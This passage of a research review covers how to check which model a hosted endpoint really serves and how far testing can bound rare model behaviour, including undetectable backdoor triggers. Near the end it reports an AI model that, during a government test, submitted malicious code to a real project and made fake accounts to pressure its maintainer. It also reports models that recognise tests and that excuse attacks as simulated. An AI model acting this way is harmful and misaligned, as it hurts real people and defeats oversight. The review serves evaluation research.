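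They tested 16 models against one another. The method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price range, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of a model against itself. A second round in September 2026, which included GPT-6 Astra, had no false alarms in 28 tests. Given these 44 tests, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. Asking GPT-6 Astra's questions cost about $0.67 per test.

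On 11 reseller platforms, 12 of 42 endpoints failed the test. Ten of the 12 were supposed to be Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models by input price in the original set. On one platform, "Claude Opus 4.6" gave mismatched answers to 47.9% of the questions, compared with 4.3% for the official endpoint. The test can't identify the cause of a gap that large, though a different model is the obvious explanation.

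The method ignores small changes by design, so that honest resellers with slightly different settings pass. It flagged none of nine services that ran quantized copies. This tolerance is useful for checking whether a reseller really provides Claude, but it is a problem for a researcher who needs exactly the same labels as before.

### Small changes, mixed traffic and recognised prompts

Cai and colleagues looked for ways a dishonest company could pass such tests, and found that quantization alone was enough to pass several. They trained programs to tell a model's responses from those of its 8-bit copy, using 10,000 examples of each, and the programs did no better than guessing. Benchmarks were hardly more useful, since Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. Asking a model for its name reveals at most its family, and a hidden instruction can change the answer.

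They also tried the test by Gao and colleagues on 8-bit copies. For smaller models it detected the change less than 20% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the much better results in the original paper. That paper's 77.4% is a median that also covers 4-bit copies and watermarks, but the paper found the test weak only for 16-bit weights. Until someone explains the disagreement, a researcher shouldn't take a passed test as evidence that a model hasn't been quantized to 8 bits.

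Detection is even harder when a company sends only some requests to an altered model. If that share is $q$, the overall distribution of responses differs from the genuine one by only $q$ times as much as the altered model's does. The number of responses needed to detect the difference grows roughly with $1/q^2$, so at $q=0.2$ the researcher needs about 25 times as many as at $q=1$. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, when an 8-bit copy answered 20% of requests, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag the genuine model. Whole models differ more from each other, so mixtures of them are easier to detect. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, two rounds of questions detected cheap substitutes 95% of the time when they answered between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models.

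A company could also recognise the prompts of a well-known test and send only those to the genuine model. A researcher can make this difficult by testing with the study's own bills, which look like its other requests. This also measures the difference that matters most to the study. Still, passing the test doesn't guarantee the same results, because a sample of a few hundred responses could easily miss the few changed labels needed to shift a small gap between parties.

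### Comparing an endpoint with its own past

Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a closed model, so a researcher using the developer's official endpoint can only compare its responses with earlier ones from the same endpoint. This can reveal a change, but it can't reveal whether the developer has served a quantized copy since the first day.

Log probabilities make such monitoring very cheap. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour, requested one token in reply and recorded the log probabilities of that token and the leading alternatives. They compared the averages from neighbouring 24-hour periods and counted only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual fluctuations. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of them, so hosting companies may not serve public weights unchanged.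 They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two companies replied to questions about particular changes but declined to give details.

Endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times per year. At that rate, an endpoint would have about a 19% chance of changing at least once during a three-month study, although the rate varied from zero to 2.2 between companies. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities at the time, and most of the newest commercial reasoning models don't return them.

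The method in the 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts to which the model's two most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose a small change to the model raises one token's probability from 50% to 50.25%. At temperature 1, it would take a huge number of calls to notice. At temperature 0.001, the program raises the ratio of the two probabilities, about 1.01, to the 1,000th power. The favoured token then appears more than 99.99% of the time, so a prompt that used to get two different answers almost always gets the same one.

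To find these prompts, the method sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get different answers. It records 50 responses to each of five such prompts, and each later check takes three responses per prompt, or 15 calls in total. Eight of the 53 endpoints monitored for 23 days showed lasting changes. The hosting company, Together AI, had announced one of them. On 29 January 2026, it began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. However, the method requires a temperature at or near zero, which many reasoning models no longer allow.

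| Test | Size of one check | What the researcher needs | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality test | 250 responses | Responses from a trusted source | Very small changes and light mixing |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 responses | A local copy of the model | 8-bit copies |
| Knowledge-boundary questions | 105 to 681 questions, ten per request | An official endpoint | Quantized copies |
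| Log probability tracking | 24 responses per period | Log probabilities and earlier records | Changes that don't affect the first token |
| Nearly tied prompts | 15 responses | Temperature near zero and earlier records | Reasoning models that hide the first token |

When a model offers neither log probabilities nor a temperature setting, a researcher can still use the general two-sample test, with the endpoint's earlier responses as the trusted source. A simpler version is to label the same 500 bills twice on the first day and again every month. If the two first-day runs disagree on 3% of the bills, and a month later 8% of the labels differ from the first run, the increase is about three and a half standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

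The questions about obscure facts can also detect changes in a model over time. Fang and colleagues retested their 16 models for several months and found no significant change in the first seven weeks. By September 2026, nearly six months after the start, ten of the eleven endpoints they retested still matched their original answers. The exception was GLM-5, whose mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. Since the test does not detect quantization, the other ten may have changed in smaller ways.

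Researchers may also need to check whether a company allows such tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or certain competitive uses in ways that could discourage independent evaluation.

### Proof from the hardware

Stronger evidence requires the company's help. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents the machine's operator can't alter. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and weights loaded there and signs it with a key built into the hardware. A user can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with a published one. This process, called attestation, would detect even a single changed weight. It would also detect mixing if every response had to come with a valid signature.

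It also adds fairly little overhead. When Cai and colleagues served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way, it produced 3% less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% less with one. The main obstacle is that companies have to adopt it. They would also have to use serving software that outsiders can inspect, and users would have to trust the maker of the processor instead of the company that runs the model.

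Attestation could help with closed models too. A developer could publish a model's fingerprint without publishing its weights. Users could then confirm that the model hadn't changed since last month, and that it was the one an outside evaluator had tested. The fingerprint would have to cover the system prompt and safety classifiers as well, or the developer could still change the responses without changing the fingerprint.

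*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less cooperation. An auditor prepares a secret pattern of word choices for each model, and the company's system adds it to the summary of the model's reasoning that users see. The auditor can later check for the pattern using only the summary. This shows which model the summary is consistent with, but a different model could have written the answer.

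### When a model is retired

Developers and hosting companies eventually withdraw their models. The study by Gao and colleagues includes endpoints from Anyscale, which closed them in August 2024, so nobody can repeat that part of the audit. A redirect can be worse for a researcher than a closure because the old program keeps running. Its requests to Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model appear to succeed but return labels from another model, which the researcher may not notice without reading the company's announcements.

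If the original researcher saved the prompts, raw responses and labels, others can still check the statistical analysis. But they can't query the retired model, so they can't find out how another prompt or a second run would have changed the results.

This matters more for studies that rely only on a model's labels. If such a study estimates a party gap and a successor model gives a different estimate, nobody can tell which is closer to the truth. A later study with a different model is still a replication of the first if both correct their estimates with hand-labelled random samples. The hand labels also remain usable after the model is withdrawn.

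Forecasting studies are harder to replicate. Suppose a researcher tested a model on bills introduced after its release, to rule out leakage. By the time that model is withdrawn, its successor's training data may include the results of the votes on those bills. Running the successor on the same bills would then test recall as well as forecasting, so a fair test would need new bills.

An open-weight model avoids these problems if someone keeps a copy. To reproduce its responses, they also need to record the numerical precision, serving software version, processor type and decoding settings. They also need to keep the batches the same or use software whose results don't depend on how inputs are batched. A closed model may still be the better choice if it makes far fewer mistakes. The researcher can then label a few hundred texts with both the closed model and an open-weight one before the closed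 model disappears, and publish both sets of labels so that later researchers can see how the two differed.

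## How far can testing show that a rare behaviour is absent, and what would internals add?

A researcher with a fixed copy of a model can run it as often as the budget allows, but can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. That is enough to estimate how often the model mislabels bills. It may not be enough when even a few failures would matter, for example if a model that answers questions from the public might occasionally explain how to make a poisonous gas. The tester then wants to show that the behaviour is absent, but the only evidence is a series of tests in which it didn't occur.

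### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on a random use, and a tester tries $n$ independent random uses. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

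After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. A single failure in those 1,000 trials would raise this upper limit to about 0.47%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs three million clean trials.

Like the intervals for average performance, this bound is valid only if the trials are random draws from the uses that matter. It also requires the grader to catch every failure. If the grader catches only half, the bound doubles to 0.6%. Repeated calls can make a test look larger than it is. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts make 1,000 trials, but if the model either always fails or never fails on each prompt, the tester has examined only 100 cases, and the bound is about 3%.

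The model owner's help doesn't save much work here. To detect an error of size $g$ in a claim of zero failures, an auditor working alone has to grade only about $3/g$ outputs, the same order of magnitude as in the assisted protocol by Couteau and colleagues.

### Forecasts from near misses

When a model passes a trial, the result doesn't show how close it came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this for each query in a test as the elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is small but positive for many queries that the model nearly always refuses. A service that receives a million queries will probably receive some with much higher elicitation probabilities than any in a test of 1,000, and the paper's method forecasts how high they will be.

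It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. They assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above $\psi$ falls along a straight line, and they fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The straight line then implies

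$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

where the slope and height of the line determine the constants $k$ and $C$.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest elicitation probability is $10^{-4}$ and the tenth highest is $10^{-6}$. These estimate the probabilities for the worst query in 1,000 and the worst in 100. Increasing the number of queries tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, therefore changes the exponent from −6 to −4, which is two thirds of its previous size. If every further tenfold increase also reduces the exponent to two thirds of its size, it will be about −2.7 for the worst query in 10,000, −1.8 for the worst in 100,000 and −1.2 for the worst in a million. The worst query in a million would then produce the behaviour about 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the worst query in the test.

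Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific sentence that contained the harmful instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

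However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a rare behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst query.

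The method takes little compute when log probabilities are available, but without them the tester has to sample responses. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers collected at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

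All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. People who want harmful instructions may change their queries once they learn what works, and the experiments don't cover that. The experiments also extrapolated by only about a thousandfold at most. The method works only if some test queries come close to triggering the failure. If a model fails only when a query contains one particular phrase, queries without the phrase may all have the same negligible probability of triggering the failure, and the ten highest scores then contain no sign of it.

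### Certain bounds for one prompt

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate bounds for a single prompt that hold with certainty instead of 95% confidence. They start with a rule that a program can check, such as "the response contains no e-mail address from this list". The aim is to find the total probability $P$ of all responses that comply:

1. Start with an empty response. All the probability is unresolved, so $P$ lies between 0 and 1.
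2. Take the most probable unresolved text. If it is unfinished, run the network once to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. If the text is a complete response, check it against the rule and add its probability to either the compliant total or the violating total.
4. Repeat until each unresolved text is improbable enough or the budget runs out. The lower bound on $P$ is the compliant total, and the upper bound is 1 minus the violating total.

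Suppose the prompt asks for an employee's address. After some steps, compliant responses have a total probability of 0.70 and responses with a listed address have a total of 0.12. The remaining 0.18 is unresolved, so $P$ must be between 0.70 and 0.88.

Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary benchmark requests with system prompts designed to provoke violations. They called a prompt safe if $P$ was at least 0.9 and risky if it was lower. On the toxicity task, Llama-3.3-70B had 279 risky prompts, one safe and 20 undecided. Qwen3-4B had 54 risky, 142 safe and 104 undecided.

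A "safe" prompt can therefore still produce a violation one time in ten. A stricter threshold would require leaving much less of the probability unresolved. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the average lower and upper bounds were 0.684 and 0.908, which leaves 22% unresolved. If 3,000 random responses to one prompt contained no violations, a tester could be 95% confident that the violation rate for that prompt is below 0.1%. When violations are rare, a tester who can accept a 5% chance of error will usually get a tighter bound from random sampling.

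The paper's comparison with sampling looks more favourable to BEAVER, which identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method on the toxicity task. But that sampling method also had to establish risk with certainty, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct responses it had seen. Ordinary statistical testing doesn't require certainty. The budget of 2,500 network runs per prompt is enough for at least 78 responses of up to 32 tokens. If 23 of those 78 violate the rule, we can be about 95% confident that the violation rate is above 20%, so the prompt is clearly risky.

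Anyone with the same weights and settings can repeat BEAVER's calculation and get the same bounds. But the calculation becomes harder as responses get longer, and the experiments limited them to only 16 or 32 tokens. The bounds also apply only to temperature 1. To draw conclusions about a whole population of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues still have to rely on sampling. They conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy population are risky for every model they tested.

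### Triggers that tests rarely contain

The hardest case for testing is a model that works normally except on a small set of inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies such models. These inputs, called triggers, make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs and a share $\delta$ of the inputs in use. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region.

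Suppose one test input in 10,000 is a trigger. A tester who draws inputs at random will need 10,000 on average to get the first trigger. The chance of drawing none in $m$ attempts is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, or approximately $e^{-m\varepsilon}$, and setting this to 0.05 gives

$$m\approx\frac{\ln 20}{\varepsilon}=\frac{2.996}{0.0001}\approx 30{,}000.$$

This is the rule of three solved for the number of trials. The table shows other test sizes.

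| Random queries | Chance of at least one trigger |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

Even a query that contains a trigger may not reveal the problem. If the model misbehaves in only one of five responses to a trigger, the tester needs about 150,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour.

Srivastava also derives a minimum error for any estimate of the risk in use. Compare a safe model with one that differs from it only on triggers. If the test contains no trigger, both models give the tester exactly the same evidence, so any estimate has to be the same for both. Let $L$ be the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs. The risks of the two models differ by at least $\delta L$, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava's theorem puts the expected error, for whichever model is estimated worse,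 at no less than

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose that triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs but one in ten inputs in use, and that the model fails on either all of them or none. The risk of failure in use is then either 10% or zero. After 1,000 random test queries, the expected error in estimating that risk is at least 2.3 percentage points. After 30,000, it could be as low as 0.12 points.

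A tester who wants to measure an average can use far fewer queries by choosing inputs carefully instead of at random. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) measures how much better a model ranks comments about one social group than comments about another. Its program trains stand-in models that agree with the responses so far, then queries the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most. To get within 0.02 of the right answer for a classifier with a deliberately added bias, the program needed 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for a random sample balanced by group. For GPT-4.1-mini, it needed 340 instead of 1,748.

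This works because responses to some texts help predict responses to others. Srivastava scatters triggers over the possible inputs as if at random, so that responses to other texts don't help predict where the triggers are. The probability that $m$ queries include a trigger is then at most $m\varepsilon$, however the tester chooses them. With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000, that is at most 10% for 1,000 queries, hardly better than random testing. But triggers scattered like this are, on average, just as rare in use as in testing. The minimum error is therefore much smaller, $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, or about 0.002 percentage points in the example.

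A trigger can be unfindable in tests but common in use only if somebody knows a secret. Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a model can plant such a trigger. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester with realistic computing power can't find it through queries. In Srivastava's version, people who use the model hold the secret and can turn every input into a trigger.

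These results show that no practical number of queries can rule out every possible hidden behaviour. Srivastava acknowledges that they don't show that trained models usually have one. The threat also depends on how the model is used. Nobody is likely to have added a secret string to congressional bills from the 1990s, so a researcher using a model to label them has more reason to worry about ordinary rare inputs, such as descriptions with badly scanned text. A tester who thinks of this possibility can collect a few hundred such descriptions and test the model on them, without waiting for them to turn up in a random sample.

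### What the white-box theorem assumes

White-box access means that the tester can see the model's weights and its activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes an input. Srivastava concludes that white-box testing overcomes the limits on black-box testing. In the theorem, the tester uses a probe, a program that reads the model's internals and decides whether an input is a trigger. If the probe correctly identifies a share $\alpha_1$ of the triggers and a share $\alpha_0$ of the other inputs, its quality is $\gamma=\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1$. To estimate the risk in use to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a probability of error of at most $\eta$, the theorem asks for

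$$m\ge\frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

inputs from actual use and as many from the test distribution.

The black-box tester in the earlier theorems has no inputs from actual use, so this isn't a fair comparison of internals with outputs. Access to those inputs is enough to overcome the limit here, with or without a probe. Suppose the probe is 90% accurate on both kinds of input, so that $\gamma=0.8$, and the tester wants an estimate within five percentage points of the true value with 95% probability. The formula gives about 61,700 inputs of each kind. A black-box tester who could draw inputs from actual use would need only about 740, because they could grade the responses and average the results.

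The proof also contains an error. Srivastava's formula is meant to correct for the probe's mistakes but doesn't. Suppose one input in ten is a trigger and the model fails on exactly those inputs. With the same 90% accurate probe and unlimited data, the formula gives a risk of about 1.2% instead of 10%.

A probe of this kind can only classify the inputs it receives, so even a perfect probe will find nothing if a test of 1,000 inputs contains no trigger. With access to the weights, a tester can search for triggers by calculating how small changes to an input would affect the output and moving step by step towards a failure. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can also miss failures that do occur.

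### When a model recognises the test

Random testing also assumes that a model responds the same way whether or not it is being tested, an assumption that has become harder to defend. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In AISI's (2026) investigation, newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of the scenario but more often stated that they were being tested.

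The better behaviour could come from better training or from recognition of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause. In Srivastava's terms, the absence of any sign of a test could be a trigger that is rare in testing but present in almost all actual use.

Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 trials but writes in 800 of them that it is probably being tested. If the tester relies only on the other 200, the upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. Even 1.5% may be too low, because a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them. The 200 trials may also differ from ordinary use in other ways.

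Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

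Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for testing its answers either. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from two open-weight models that were completing code. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of failing it in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

### Bias that the prompts missed

In a 2024 paper, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need white-box access, because it lets auditors search more widely for failures and study what causes them. Cyberey, Ji and Evans agree in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), but they note that the earlier paper gives no concrete method for such an audit and propose one for measuring bias.

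Their method changes a concept inside the network instead of in the prompt. To measure gender bias, they give the model many sentences with different gender associations and find the direction in which its activations change from masculine to feminine. This direction is the steering vector $v$. The auditor then gives the model a prompt that doesn't mention gender and takes its activations $h$ at one layer of the network. After removing any existing component along $v$ to get $h_0$, the auditor adds a chosen amount:

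$$h'=h_0+\lambda v.$$

The auditor varies $\lambda$ from −1 to 1, lets the network finish its calculation each time, and fits a line to the outputs. The slope of the line is the bias score.

Cyberey and colleagues had four open-weight models judge whether 1,000 loan applicants were bad credit risks. They ran the usual black-box test, which changes the stated gender and compares the results, and a second one that left gender out but added first names. The table shows the effect on the predicted probability of bad credit, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that the model rated women as better risks than men.

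| Model | Steering vector | Stated gender | Names given almost only to one sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.4 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.7 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

An auditor who changed only the stated gender would have concluded that Llama-3.1-8B was almost unbiased. The steering vector suggested that it was biased, and the test with names confirmed this. Internals therefore helped show where to look, but a black-box auditor could have found the same bias by trying names first. The size of the bias measured by steering isn't strictly comparable with the sizes from the other two tests, because the steering score depends on how the researchers scale the vector.

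The results for race were less consistent. The models read a statement by a defendant and decided whether to convict. For the legal model Saul-7B, a steering vector from one dataset gave a bias of 19.7 points against Black defendants, while a vector from another dataset gave 4.6. In the two black-box tests, comparing statements in African American and mainstream English gave 2.9 points, but when the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often. For the other three models, the two steering vectors agreed much better than the two black-box tests did.

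Steering can also produce activations that no real prompt would cause. A high score then shows that the model's decision depends on the concept internally, but not how often the model would treat real applicants or defendants differently. All the models had around 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method also assumes that a concept such as gender corresponds to a single direction, which isn't true of every concept.

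### Flaws that queries found

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how much an auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could find without access to a model's internals. The audited models were small statistical models, not language models, and predicted death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about a patient.

Liu and Yang trained eight such models on data from a large clinical trial. They made three copies of each, planting one flaw in every copy. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value, such as a particular blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could make up any patients and request predictions for them, but it couldn't see the models' internals and didn't know which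 models had planted flaws.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 flawed models, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%. All three misses involved the smallest of the reversed effects. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found the flaw in all 24 models.

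The main problem was the number of other reports. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these described something that was in the model but too small to pass the threshold, while 15% of the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find. Models without a planted flaw received about 17 reports per audit, compared with 10 for flawed models. But GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 audits where it found it, and the auditor can check each report with further queries.

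Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks and asked it to write a formula that reproduced their predictions. With the weights, its formulas explained 95.1% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 94.7% when it could only query the networks. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this comparison doesn't show whether the weights would have helped it find one.

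The result doesn't carry over to rare behaviour in language models. The planted subgroups contained 6% to 13% of the patients, so a random sample of 100 patients would include at least one member of the smallest subgroup 99.8% of the time. The prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for. And 25 numbers describe each patient completely, whereas a language model's input can be any text.

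### Holding the weights and understanding them

Many benefits of having a model's weights don't depend on understanding them. A saved file is a fixed function, so different testers can pool their clean trials if they sample the same kind of use. If thirty teams each run 1,000 clean trials on the same file, they have 30,000 in total, which lowers the upper bound on the behaviour's rate from 0.3% to 0.01%. With a commercial endpoint, they would first have to show through identity tests that the model hadn't changed between their trials.

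The file also has a date, so nothing that happened later can have leaked into it. It gives full access to the token probabilities, which BEAVER requires and which let Jones and colleagues make their forecasts with much less computation. These probabilities are outputs, so using them doesn't require explaining what any of the billions of weights does.

Ruling out a behaviour on prompts that nobody has tried would require understanding the network well enough to show that nothing in it can produce that behaviour. Steering vectors and probes fall far short of that, because they measure what happens inside the network only on inputs the tester has chosen. Srivastava argues that a cryptographic trigger would also leave none of the patterns in weights and activations that some existing detection methods look for.

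If a model's weights are published, anyone can fine-tune it, and trials in which the original didn't show the behaviour don't count towards a bound on how often the altered version shows it.
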